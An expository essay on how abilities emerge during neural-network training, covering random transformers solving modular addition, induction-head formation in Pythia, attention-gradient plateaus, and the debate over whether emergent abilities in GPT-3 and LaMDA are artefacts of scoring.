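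Zhong and Andreas ran a cleaner test without deleting anything. They gave a two-layer transformer random weights, froze the middle layers, and trained only the input layer, which turns symbols and their positions into lists of numbers, and the output layer, which turns the result into an answer. For addition modulo 199, they trained about 204,000 weights and left 25 million random. The network solved 100% of the unseen pairs. It also learned to look up items in a list, add ten-digit numbers and check whether brackets balance.

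"Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers" concludes that some algorithmic capabilities are present in transformers before training, and that training only has to find a suitable way to encode the inputs and outputs. This is too strong for modular addition. The trained input layer had arranged the numbers in circles, and further measurements pointed to the same kind of algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found. Placing 199 unrelated symbols in order around a circle and reading off the answer at the end are large parts of knowing how to add them, and training supplied both. The random layers presumably contributed the multiplication in between.

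Their own controls support this more modest reading. When they trained only the output layer, the network got 47.9% of the training pairs right but only 0.4% of the unseen ones, compared with 0.5% for guessing. If the untrained network could already add, a trained output layer should have been able to extract the answers. *Grokking modular arithmetic* also reports that models with fixed random features do not grok such tasks. Training only the input layer gave 1.2% on unseen pairs. Width also mattered. With a width of 16 instead of 1,024, the random network scored 1.3%, while a fully trained network of the same width reached 97.2%.

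Random layers did badly on other tasks. When Zhong and Andreas trained networks to memorise arbitrary associations, a fully trained network learned 80.5% of them and one with random layers learned 4.5%. Random transformers could imitate other small transformers only if those were very narrow. Random layers work for computations that need few dimensions at a time, such as addition on a circle.

The experiment still weakens the argument against first instances, though not in the way its title suggests. If wide random layers already multiply their inputs in many rough combinations, the parts of an addition circuit don't all have to appear together. A slightly circular input layer, combined with an output layer slightly matched to it, can already lower the loss a little. The accidental sensitivity of a random hidden unit played a similar role in the parity networks. Zhong and Andreas acknowledge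 that it is unknown whether ordinary training takes this route. They also trained on 95% of the pairs, so their result has no bearing on the long delay.

### Whether the parts must line up first

Xu's experiments could suggest the opposite conclusion, that the solution does not exist until many weight matrices are coordinated. A weight matrix is a table of the weights that connect one stage of a network to the next. Xu took networks that had finished grokking and tried to rebuild them from compressed versions of the changes made during training. Keeping only the 64 strongest patterns of change in each matrix gave average accuracies between 3% and 87%, depending on the model and the weight decay, compared with about 99% for the intact networks. Compressing the matrices together to half their components gave accuracies between 1% and 11%. Keeping the five main directions of the path that all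 the weights had followed during training restored accuracy to between 93% and 99%.

The path ends at the finished weights, so its main directions contain most of the total change, which makes the success of that last method less surprising. The failures are more informative. They occurred even though Xu left the trained input and output layers untouched, and they show that the finished solution depends on coordinated changes in many matrices.

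But a solution that breaks when part of it is removed can still have developed gradually. In the two-weight network, setting either weight to zero destroys the output, yet the output grew smoothly from almost nothing. Removing part of a finished circuit does not recreate its half-grown state, in which every part was present but weak. Only earlier checkpoints can show when a solution first appeared, and for modular addition they showed gradual growth.

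### Grokking in language-model pretraining

Grokking in the original sense should be rare in pretraining, when a language model learns to predict text, because pretraining goes through most of the text only about once. When Nanda and colleagues trained networks on other tasks with fresh examples at every step, the losses on training and unseen examples fell together. A language model's training loss can also fall suddenly, but this differs from grokking, in which the training loss is already low before the loss on unseen examples falls.

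Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, report a local form of delayed generalisation in OLMoE, a model with seven billion weights that sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. They compared ten checkpoints and counted a training text as memorised once the model's loss on it became low and stayed close to its final value. They grouped texts by when they were memorised, grouped benchmark questions by when the model began answering them correctly, and paired groups with similar content. In all four pairs they plot for mathematics, the model began answering the questions correctly well after it had memorised the texts. They found no moment at which the model as a whole moved from memorising to generalising.

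This is weak evidence for grokking. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a text may count as memorised before the model has read it, in which case the low loss is already a kind of generalisation. Grouping questions by the date on which their answers became correct will also produce a sharp rise on that date, whatever the cause. And predicting a text is easier than answering questions on its subject, so a lag between the two is unsurprising. Their observations inside the model are more interesting. After the loss on a group of texts had settled, the routes that different texts took through the experts kept becoming more alike. The modular-addition network also kept changing internally while its loss on the training data stayed flat, but the link between the changes in routing and better answers is so far a correlation.

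*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) makes a narrower claim about grammar. It follows three small models, with 35 to 130 million weights, through early pretraining and tests them on five grammatical phenomena. The models reached high accuracy sooner on test sentences whose critical phrase had appeared word for word in the training text than on the other test sentences. The paper compares this gap with random splits of the same sizes to guard against chance differences between groups, but it does not rule out that the phrases found in the training text were easier because they use more common words. The models had probably also seen the grammatical rule many times in other phrases, as the paper acknowledges, so the delay concerns how widely they could apply a rule and does not show how they first acquired it.

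## Copying circuits in language models

Nanda and colleagues could trace their circuit because their network only did addition. Language models learn many things at once, but researchers have also traced how a small circuit develops in them during training. The circuit continues repeated text and needs two attention heads working together. It is a modern case of Mivart's incipient stages, since it is not obvious how half of the circuit would reduce the loss.

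### Attention and the induction head

A transformer holds a list of numbers for every token in its input and updates these lists layer by layer. Attention heads move information from one token's list to another's. At each position, a head computes a query from the current token's list, and a key and a value from the list of every token so far. It multiplies the query and each key entry by entry and adds up the products, which gives each token a score. It then converts the scores into shares that sum to 1 and adds the values to the current list in those proportions. If five tokens all score 0, each gets a 20% share, but if one scores 5 instead, its share rises to 97%. Researchers call the set of shares the head's attention pattern.

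The copying circuit uses two heads in different layers. Suppose the text so far is A B C A B, where each letter stands for a token. The pattern continues with C.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | C | A | B |
| Mark left by the first head | none | after A | after B | after C | after A |

1. At every position, the first head puts nearly all its attention on the token just before and copies that token's identity into the current list. This leaves the marks in the bottom row.
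2. At position 5, the second head computes a query from the token B that fits the key "after B". Only position 3 has that mark, so it gets nearly all the attention.
3. The second head copies the token at position 3, which raises the probability that the model gives to C.

The first is a previous-token head and the second is an induction head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by the behaviour in steps 2 and 3, called prefix matching and copying. The circuit works for any tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in the training text, so it is more general than a set of memorised phrases.

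Without the mark, the key at position 3 would reflect only the token C, and the query from B would have nothing to match. The model also needs the induction head to turn the marks into a prediction of C.

### Early reports of sudden formation

*Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that induction heads formed in a narrow stretch of training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, in the models that Olsson and colleagues followed. Before that, the models relied on how common each token was, and an earlier occurrence of A B did not improve their predictions. In the same stretch, the models became much better at in-context learning (using earlier text to predict later text), and the training loss had a small bump.

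Changes that happen at the same time need not be cause and effect, so Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture. They built information about the preceding token into every key, which supplied the first head's contribution from the start. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, which they otherwise never do, and deeper models made the transition earlier. Similarly, if one weight in the two-weight network is already at full size, the other learns without a plateau, like the single weight in the simplest network.

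In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) found a similar sequence in BERT, an older language model that learns to fill in missing words. During a sharp drop in the loss, some heads began to attend along grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its subject. Accuracy on a grammar test improved only afterwards. When the researchers suppressed these attention patterns, the grammatical ability appeared later, which is stronger evidence that the patterns are a precursor than their timing alone.

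### Fifty training runs

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for capabilities that appear suddenly in Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. They used models of five sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights), with ten runs of each size from different seeds. Each run has 154 checkpoints, with one before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 to step 143,000.

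They tested each capability with a single prompt. A capability had emerged in a run if the final checkpoint gave the correct next token a higher probability than any other token. The point of emergence was the first moment at which this was true, which they placed halfway between the first successful checkpoint and the one before it. There were four tasks:

- **Copying:** supply the last token of a string that the prompt has already shown once in full.
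- **In-context repetition:** complete "atten-" with "tion" after an earlier occurrence of the word.
- **Pattern completion:** give the next entry of a numbered list.
- **Indirect object identification:** given a sentence about John and Mary in which John hands something over, name Mary as the recipient.

All ten runs at 160 million weights and all ten at 410 million learned to copy, but some of the smaller runs never did. Larger models learned to copy earlier on average, though the timing varied widely with the seed among successful runs of the same size, as it does for arithmetic. In-context repetition emerged early even in small models.

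The probability of the correct token stayed very small until the capability emerged, then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. A probability can take any value between 0 and 1, so the jump does not come from scoring answers as right or wrong.

### Moving attention patterns back in time

Baherwani and colleagues then tested what the model had been missing just before the jump. They recorded every head's attention pattern on the prompt at the first successful checkpoint. Then they ran the preceding checkpoint on the same prompt, forcing one head at a time to use its later pattern without changing any weights. They ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the correct token, then inserted the later patterns of the top 16 into the earlier checkpoint all at once.

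This restored most of the performance the model gained between the two checkpoints, and moving more heads restored more. On the copying task, the top heads included a previous-token head and a copying head, and the model needed both. At the earlier checkpoint, these two heads spread their attention almost evenly over the prompt.

Given the right attention patterns, the earlier checkpoint could therefore already carry a token's identity forward and turn it into a prediction, which is most of what the task requires. It lacked only those patterns, much as the citrate bacteria had the transporter gene but lacked a promoter that worked when oxygen was present.

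The result looks a little better than it should, because the researchers picked the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt. The transplanted patterns also contain the hard part of the solution, which is identifying the token to copy. But they would have had little effect if the earlier checkpoint had been unable to use that token.

It is less certain how sudden the change was. Pythia trains on about two million tokens per step, so neighbouring checkpoints are about two billion tokens apart. Olsson and colleagues observed induction heads forming over about 2.5 billion tokens. Even a smooth process of that length would fit into one or two of the gaps between checkpoints.

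Single prompts are also a narrow test. Baherwani and colleagues used them because success on different prompts for the same task emerged at different times, so combining prompts would have blurred the jump. In seven runs of the largest model, they compared the top 16 heads for pairs of copying prompts. On average, two prompts shared about six heads, where chance would give one or two. In one run they shared only two. The point at which a model succeeds on one prompt is therefore not quite the point at which it learned to copy. All the models had fewer than a billion weights and the tasks were elementary, so it remains open whether more sophisticated abilities depend on attention patterns in the same way.

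### Tasks with a known attention pattern

In real text, nobody knows which attention pattern is the correct one. Baherwani and colleagues therefore built two tasks in which they did know.

In the linear-map task, the model reads 16 random bits and then predicts 16 more. Each new bit is the parity of three of the first 16, and the model has to learn which three for each. When a one-layer transformer with eight heads learned the task, its loss fell in sharp drops separated by long plateaus. Each drop came from solving one output bit. In one drop that the researchers examined closely, two heads went from attending almost evenly at step 2,500 to attending to the right input bits at step 3,000. The order in which the model solved the bits depended on the random seed.

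They then varied the number of input bits and how many of them each output depended on:

| Input bits | Result after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| 8 | learned for any number of relevant bits |
| 16 | hardest when about half the bits were relevant |
| 32 | almost never learned, unless one bit or all of them were relevant |

The number of candidate subsets is also largest in the middle, with 12,870 for 8 bits out of 16 compared with 560 for 3 out of 16. When all the bits are relevant, the output bits are all identical, so a model can remove most of the loss by copying one output bit to the next without computing any parity. Success in that case does not contradict the evidence that long parities are out of reach.

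The second task uses cellular automata, rows of coloured cells that change in steps. A lookup table determines each cell's next colour from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. The model reads 16 successive rows in four colours. There are 256 possible tables, so the model has to work out from the earlier rows which one applies. The attention pattern is simple, because each cell always depends on the same three cells in the row above. But a four-layer transformer stayed on the plateau for longer when the rows were longer, and with 512 cells per row it made no progress in 10,000 training steps. Increasing the number of possible tables mostly didn't change the plateau's length, even though it makes the task harder overall.

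Pulkit Gopalani and Wei Hu had found in 2025 that transformers on such tasks stay on a plateau until they learn the right attention pattern, and that pushing them towards it speeds up training. Baherwani and colleagues applied the same push by adding a constant to the scores of the correct tokens. With 16 input bits, eight of them relevant, the model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps without the push but learned the task in fewer than 1,000 with it. In the cellular automata, the push shortened the plateau to about 100 steps, regardless of row length.

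### Why attention takes so long to find its target

The formula for attention explains much of this. The gradient for a token's score is the token's current share of attention multiplied by its advantage over the average token. A head that spreads its attention evenly over 8,192 tokens gives the right one a share of 1/8,192, so the gradient for that token's score is correspondingly small.

Suppose the loss falls by 1 as the share *a* of the right token goes from 0 to 1, and training adjusts only that token's score. Its advantage over the average is then 1 − *a*, so the score rises at the rate *a*(1 − *a*). A rise in the score changes the share by a further factor of *a*(1 − *a*), which gives

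d*a*/d*t* = *a*²(1 − *a*)²

If the attention is even at the start, the times are:

| Tokens to choose from | Time until the share reaches one half | Time to go from one tenth to nine tenths |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 71 | 27 |
| 512 | 523 | 27 |
| 8,192 | 8,209 | 27 |

The wait grows in proportion to the number of tokens, but the jump at the end always takes the same time. The share's growth rate depends on the square of the share, whereas in the selection equation it depends on the share itself. Under the selection equation, a favoured variant that starts at 1/8,192 of the population would reach half in only 9 units of time. Adding a constant to the score removes the wait by raising the initial share. For example, adding 5 to the score of one token among 64 raises its share from 1.6% to 70%.

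A real head computes its scores from queries and keys, so training must coordinate more weights than in this calculation. How often a pattern is useful in the training data should matter too. In 2025, Nicolas Zucchet and colleagues developed a theory of how a task's structure governs the emergence of such concentrated attention in small transformers. They found that this attention emerges abruptly and that its emergence depends on repetition in the training data.

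Architecture also matters. Adding heads consistently lowered the final loss on both of Baherwani and colleagues' tasks. They suggest that each head searches for the pattern independently, which would make the first success partly a matter of luck, but they did not test this directly. MLP-Mixer, which learns one fixed table for combining positions instead of computing scores, learned the linear map about ten times as fast as a transformer. It did worse on the cellular automata, probably because it had to learn the same pattern separately for each position.

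Softmax gives every token a nonzero share of attention, so the gradient towards attending to the right token is never exactly zero, provided that attending to it would lower the loss. That condition may fail in an induction circuit, because attending to the right token helps only if the rest of the circuit can use it.

### Whether half a circuit pays

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied this in small attention-only transformers with two layers of eight heads each. Each input showed two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, then repeated one of the characters, and the model had to give that character's label. For example, if letters stand for characters and digits for labels, the correct answer to A 0 B 1 A is 0. The researchers assigned labels at random for every input, so the model could find the answer only in the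 input itself.

With five labels, guessing would give 20% accuracy. The networks soon reached 50% and stayed there for a long time, because they had learned to give equal probability to the two labels in the input. Then accuracy rose quickly to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

By the end of training, many of the second-layer heads had become induction heads. The strongest could solve 98% of cases with the others switched off, and the others together did about as well without it. Singh and colleagues therefore describe the heads' contributions as additive. But each of these heads is a complete second half of the circuit, so this does not show that half a circuit is useful on its own. *Understanding AI from the Inside* attributes the sharp transition to the combined effect of many gradually developing heads. That cannot be the whole explanation, because networks with only one second-layer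 head throughout training also made a sharp transition, though somewhat later.

Singh and colleagues traced the transition to three parts of the circuit:

- Marking: the first-layer head attends to the previous token and copies it forward.
- Matching: the second-layer head matches its query to the right mark.
- Copying: the second-layer head passes the label on to the output.

To study marking, matching and copying separately, the researchers fixed some of these parts in their finished form from the start of training and let the network learn the rest. The transition took about 200,000 steps with nothing fixed and about 75,000 with marking fixed. When only copying was left to learn, the loss fell smoothly, with no plateau. It fell almost as smoothly when only matching was left.

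The chain of three weights behaves this way, and Singh and colleagues use a similar product of three factors as their model. In the chain, the time to reach half the target falls from about 1,000 units to 6.9 if one weight starts at full size instead of 0.001, and to 0.7 if two do.

The chain also shows why it is ambiguous to ask whether half a circuit helps, since finished parts can barely improve performance and still make the last part much easier to learn. With two weights at 1 and the third at 0.001, the output is 0.001, so the network is nearly as bad at the task as one with no finished parts. But the slope for the missing weight is about a million times as steep as when all three weights are at 0.001.

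### The claim that there is no partial credit

Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, argues that a capability appears when the last parts of its circuit line up by chance in a single event, and that having all parts but one gives no benefit. In this account, the expected wait grows exponentially with the number of missing parts, however many are already in place. The paper is an unreviewed July 2026 preprint by a single independent researcher, whereas *What needs to go right for an induction head?* appeared in the proceedings of the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning.

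Dong tested the claim about missing parts on parity rules. Small transformers first learned to use some of the relevant bits and then had to learn a rule that needed more. When three bits were missing, the median wait was 4,550 steps for a rule with three bits in total, 6,225 for one with four and 5,412 for one with five. The similarity fits Dong's prediction, but the uncertainty is large because all three 95% intervals span at least 1,275 to 8,050 steps. More importantly, parity rules give no partial credit, so the experiment cannot show that circuits in language models give none either.

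For language models, Dong relies on ablation, which means switching off part of a network and measuring how much of a capability remains. Dong tested seven capabilities, including copying and indirect object identification, in Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million weights, at five checkpoints between steps 1,000 and 16,000. The test used the 32 cases in which the model had the capability and at least two attention heads were individually necessary for it. If *K* necessary heads contributed equally, removing one would leave 1 − 1/*K* of the capability, or 50% to 83% in these cases. Removing one left a median of 17%, and less than predicted in all 32 cases. Removing a random other head left 100%.

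The test is seriously flawed because Dong counted a head as part of the circuit only if removing it destroyed the capability, which almost guaranteed large losses. This criterion also excluded circuits in which several heads can replace one another, which Dong found to be common later in training. In the largest models at the final checkpoint, switching off any single head left copying accuracy unchanged at 95%. The paper also reports 120 combinations, although three sizes, five checkpoints and seven capabilities make only 105.

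Even a sound version of this test could not show how a circuit formed. As with the networks that Xu compressed, a solution that stops working when one part is removed can still have formed gradually, so the test does not show that the parts had to arise together by chance.

Dong's estimates for language models are hard to reconcile with a large chance barrier. One more missing part made the wait at least 11 times as long in the parity task, but only about 1.26 times as long in Pythia. Dong concludes that real circuits do not form through a blind search. Dong also accepts that parts with uses of their own form early, and limits the claim about chance to the final step.

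Better evidence for chance comes from the spread of waiting times in the small transformers. Dong repeated some settings with 60 seeds. In easy settings, all runs took nearly the same time. In the hardest, the times were spread almost as they would be if success had the same small probability at every step, so that a long run without success would be no closer to it. Barak and colleagues found the opposite in their parity networks, where the weights moved steadily during the plateau. Dong's explanation is that small batches can make the noise much larger than the slope. That is plausible, given how weak the slope is for parity, but the networks solved the task in the hardest settings by a shortcut, so those settings provide little evidence about how many parts had to be in place at once.

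Dong also disputes Baherwani and colleagues' conclusion that the timing of emergence is random. In five Pythia models, the induction head formed at about 1.24 times the step at which the previous-token head did. Dong used this ratio to predict when the induction head formed in six other models, with a median error of 5%. The two findings are compatible, because if the seed affects when the previous-token head forms, the induction head's timing will vary with it even at a fixed ratio. Dating the heads precisely also requires interpolation, because the early checkpoints at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000 are much more than 24% apart.

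Another experiment supports both sides' emphasis on attention patterns. Dong trained a 70-million-weight Pythia model on plain text for so long that it could no longer learn induction when repeated passages were added to the training data. Resetting the weights that produce queries and keys restored its ability to learn induction in all six runs, while resetting the weights that determine what the heads copy restored it in none. The model had lost the ability to form a new attention pattern, which Baherwani and colleagues' models also lacked before the jump.

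### Other uses for the parts

The output of a previous-token head is probably useful by itself in ordinary text, which would make this head a precursor. A model can often predict the next token better from the last two tokens than from the last one alone. Almost any word can follow "of", but far fewer are likely after "because of". The previous-token head also formed before the induction head in the Pythia models that Dong measured, which fits this account.

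Copying also lowers the loss on its own, without marks or matching. In Singh and colleagues' task, guessing between the two labels in the input instead of among all five lowers the loss from 1.61 to 0.69, more than half of the total possible improvement. But the heads that first produce this improvement may not be the ones that later copy in the circuit. Singh and colleagues found that first-layer heads contributed directly to the output early in training but not at the end, so the second layer may have learned to copy separately.

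Matching is the step least likely to be useful on its own, because it needs the marks. Training can still find it once marking and copying are in place, as the smooth learning curve showed. On this account, an induction circuit in a language model would arise because these two precursors make the gradient toward matching steep.

Singh and colleagues' task comes close to rewarding only the complete circuit, as Lenski and colleagues did with EQU. Because the characters and labels are random, a head that marks each label with what preceded it should not help unless a second head uses that information. The induction circuit formed anyway, whereas EQU did not. The gradient apparently built the marking head without a separate reward for it.

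That result may not carry over to long texts. The input in Singh and colleagues' task has only five tokens, so even an untrained head gives the right one about a fifth of its attention. Pythia models read up to 2,048 tokens at a time, and the gradient towards attending to any one of them starts out hundreds of times weaker. A marking head that is useful for other reasons could then make the copying circuit form far sooner, even if training could in principle produce the circuit without it.

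Baherwani and colleagues have preliminary evidence that earlier skills help. Before training models with 160 million weights on ordinary text, they trained them briefly on artificial data, either nested brackets or cellular automata, which also require the model to look back at earlier tokens. In-context repetition then emerged sooner than in models without this preparation, even counting the extra training. The bracket training used only about 33 million tokens, equivalent to about 16 ordinary training steps. The preparation did not consistently speed up pattern completion. With only four seeds and such large differences between runs, the size of any benefit is uncertain.

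## Multi-digit arithmetic across model sizes

The best-known claims about new capabilities in language models come from comparing finished models of different sizes, whereas studies of copying circuits follow training from checkpoint to checkpoint. Small models appeared unable to add three-digit numbers, while larger models of the same design could. Since 2022, researchers have debated whether such jumps reflect a change in the models or only the way people score them.

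### Arithmetic in GPT-3 and LaMDA

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a graph of performance against model size, the score stays close to random guessing up to some size and then rises well above it. The paper collects dozens of examples from earlier work.

The arithmetic examples used few-shot prompting, in which the tester puts a few solved problems in the model's input before a new one, without changing any weights. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion weights, each on 300 billion tokens. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion weights, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. For sums with four- or five-digit numbers,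 Wei and colleagues put the threshold at the largest GPT-3.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, reports that the largest model solved 100% of two-digit additions and 80.2% of three-digit ones. It places the jump between 13 and 175 billion weights, whereas Wei and colleagues already credit the 13-billion-weight model with three-digit sums. The threshold evidently depends on how far above zero a score must be to count as success. OpenAI trained no GPT-3 model between those two sizes, and the larger is more than 13 times the size of the smaller, so even a gradual rise would look like a jump.

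Performance on arithmetic did not always jump as models grew. When Wei and colleagues sorted the tasks in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests contributed by many researchers, they listed several tests of simple arithmetic among those on which performance improved smoothly with size. They were surprised at how few of the arithmetic tasks showed a jump.

Each point on such a graph shows a different model at the end of its own training run, so a jump between the 13-billion-weight and 175-billion-weight models does not show how either learned to add. Suppose four models follow the learning curve of the two-weight network and, in order of size, reach times 4, 6, 7 and 8 on it before training stops. Their final outputs would be 0.3%, 14%, 55% and 90% of the target. A graph of final output against model size would rise steeply, even though the largest model passed through all the lower values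 during training.

Model size is also not the only influence. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, LaMDA with 137 billion weights and GPT-3 with 175 billion scored close to chance, while PaLM, a newer Google model, did better with 62 billion. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data and a different way of encoding digits may explain the difference. *Evaluating Transformer Language Models on Arithmetic Operations Using Number Decomposition* (2023) reports that GPT-2, GPT-3's much smaller predecessor, achieved high accuracy on four- and five-digit problems after extra training on numbers split into digits. Small networks can therefore learn to add long numbers. The thresholds that Wei and colleagues collected apply to what models learn from ordinary text and can do when prompted with a few examples.

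### Scoring the whole answer

A five-digit answer counts as correct only if every digit is right. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that this rule alone can produce a jump. If each of *L* digits is right with probability *q*, independently of the others, then

probability that the whole answer is right = *q*ᴸ

For five-digit answers, raising *q*, the chance of getting a single digit right, from 0.5 to 0.9 raises accuracy on whole answers nineteenfold, from 3% to 59%.

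Schaeffer and colleagues combined this formula with scaling laws, the observation that a language model's loss falls smoothly with its size, roughly as a power of it. In the following illustration, the numbers are invented, and the loss per digit halves whenever the model becomes ten times as large:

| Weights | Loss per digit | Each digit right | Whole answer right | Wrong digits per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
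| 100 million | 1.6 | 20% | 0.03% | 4.0 |
| 1 billion | 0.8 | 45% | 2% | 2.8 |
| 10 billion | 0.4 | 67% | 14% | 1.6 |
| 100 billion | 0.2 | 82% | 37% | 0.9 |
| 1 trillion | 0.1 | 90% | 61% | 0.5 |

On a test of 100 sums, the smallest of these models would almost certainly score zero and appear unable to do the task at all. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that digits are not independent, but the formula only needs to be roughly right for their argument to hold.

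"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested the four GPT-3 models then open to the public, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion weights, on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy on answers of four or five digits rose sharply with size. When the same outputs were scored by edit distance, the number of tokens that must be added, deleted or replaced to correct an answer, performance improved gradually. A larger set of test problems showed that even the smallest model was above chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers grew longer, as the formula predicts.

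This is good evidence that the small models were not at zero. The evidence that performance improves smoothly with size is weaker, because there are only four models and none between 6.7 and 175 billion weights, a 26-fold gap.

For BIG-Bench, Schaeffer and colleagues used a list of emergent abilities that Wei had compiled by hand. More than 92% of them appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and a rule that gives full marks if the model assigns the correct option the highest probability. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-Bench uses these two rules. A more direct test used multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA had shown a jump. The jump disappeared when the researchers rescored the tasks with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the model's probabilities.

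They also created jumps in image networks, where they knew of no earlier reports of jumps. They trained networks of increasing size to compress and reconstruct images, and the average error fell smoothly. But when they counted only the images with an error below a cut-off, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. Another network classified handwritten characters better and better as it grew, but seemed to improve suddenly when they required it to get several characters right in a row.

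These experiments prove that a scoring rule can create a jump, but not that scoring rules created all the reported jumps, as the paper acknowledges in its limitations section. Schaeffer went further in an article by Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, where he attributed the appearance of emergence entirely to the choice of metric. According to Quanta Magazine, other scientists thought the work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, still describes the suddenness of emergence as contested.

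### Better scores without better answers

Wei and colleagues had already looked at smoother measures. They plotted the loss on the correct answers for six BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA showed a jump. The loss improved with model size even while accuracy was still close to chance. On the three tasks in which the model writes out an answer, one of them arithmetic, the loss curve also had an "elbow" at the size where accuracy rose, so the improvement was continuous but not perfectly steady.

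The other three tasks were multiple-choice, and the loss on their wrong options fell as well. Larger models gave less extreme probabilities, which lowers the average loss even if they cannot identify the correct option. Suppose a question has two options, and a small model picks one at random and gives it a probability of 99%. Its loss on the correct answer is 0.01 half the time and 4.6 the other half, averaging 2.3. A larger model that is no better at identifying the correct option but gives each one 50% has a loss of 0.69. The loss has fallen by 70%, but accuracy is still 50%. In LaMDA, the probabilities of right and wrong options separated only at the size where accuracy rose sharply.

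Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that the Brier score has the same weakness. On questions with four options, a model that always gives each one 25% scores 0.75, where lower is better. A model that gives 100% to a random option scores 1.5 on average. A fall from 1.5 to 0.75 would look like steady progress, although neither model does better than chance. The smooth curves that Schaeffer and colleagues found for LaMDA may therefore partly reflect a decrease in overconfidence.

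### A threshold within single runs

Du and colleagues also measured performance during training. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text and saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. They then plotted each checkpoint's score on twelve tests against its pretraining loss.

Models of all three sizes followed nearly the same curve, so a small model did about as well as a large one with the same loss. Size still matters because a larger model reaches a lower loss on the same amount of text. If an ability appears at a certain loss, it will also seem to appear at a certain size when all models in a family are trained on the same amount of text.

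Performance improved from the beginning on eight of the tests. On the other four, it stayed at the level of random guessing until the loss had fallen to about 2.2, then climbed gradually. These four were MMLU and C-Eval, which are multiple-choice exams in English and Chinese respectively, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a collection of arithmetic word problems. The value of 2.2 doesn't generalize, because the loss depends on the training text and on how the model divides it into tokens.

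Du and colleagues repeated the analysis of the two exams, MMLU and C-Eval, using the probability that the model gave to the correct option. This probability also stayed at chance until the same point, which answers the objection about scoring rules for these exams. They did not run the same check on the word problems, where a model has to get several steps right to score at all, so the formula of Schaeffer and colleagues could still explain the threshold there.

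A flat score at chance may also hide slow growth, like that on the plateau of the two-weight network, because a very small rise in the probability of the correct option would be too small to detect in a noisy exam score. Du and colleagues show that, on some tests, performance rises above chance at a fairly definite point in training, even on a continuous measure. Their results don't show what the model was learning before that point.

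### Two clusters of runs

The studies of GPT-3 and LaMDA compared one model per size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to add, using 200 seeds per size. To make the task easier, they let the models write answers backwards, starting with the units digit, and added hints marking each digit's position. The training sums had up to 35 digits and the test sums had 40. The test therefore measures whether a model can add numbers longer than those it trained on, not whether it can add at all.

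At many sizes, the runs formed two clusters, one with high accuracy on the longer sums and one with low accuracy. Larger models had a greater share of successful runs, and those runs were more accurate. No run succeeded at the smallest size. The successful cluster appeared abruptly at three layers in one series and at two attention heads per layer in another, but most runs at those sizes still failed.

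An invented example shows how such clusters can produce almost any curve. Let failing runs score 2% and successful runs 90%, whatever the size, and let only the share of successful runs change:

| Size | Runs that succeed | Average score | Most common score | One run per size, family A | One run per size, family B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 11% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 30% | 28% | 2% | 2% | 90% |
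| 3 | 45% | 42% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 4 | 55% | 50% | 90% | 2% | 90% |
| 5 | 70% | 64% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 6 | 90% | 81% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The average score rises smoothly with model size, but hardly any single model scores near the average. The most common score jumps from 2% to 90% between sizes 3 and 4, although the share of successful runs grows only from 45% to 55%. A laboratory that trains one model per size will see a single clean jump about 40% of the time, at a size that depends on luck. In nearly all other families, scores will go up and down as size increases, as they do in B. Using the same seed for every size does not help, because it produces unrelated starting weights in networks of different sizes.

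Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in their real runs. Accuracy jumped suddenly with some seeds and followed a nearly straight line with others. The most common accuracy across seeds rose sharply, while the mean rose more gradually.

To check whether the clusters came from all-or-nothing scoring, they also measured each model's highest loss on any single token of the answer, averaged over the test sums. The two clusters remained, even though this measure has no cut-off. An average over all tokens would have hidden them, because a model that fails on long sums still gets most digits right. Schaeffer and colleagues' objection therefore does not account for these clusters.

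Entirely smooth learning can produce two clusters, so they don't by themselves show that some runs find the solution by chance and others do not. In the two-weight network, for example, the steep rise takes only 2.2 units of time, however long the wait before it. If runs reach the halfway point at times spread evenly between 4 and 14, and training stops at time 9, only about 22% of them will be partway through the rise.

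The more likely explanation here seems to be that several ways of adding work equally well up to 35 digits, but only some still work at 40. Different waiting times are a less likely explanation, since Zhao and colleagues trained their models until they converged on the training sums. The loss never includes a 40-digit sum, so any ability to solve one is a by-product of training.

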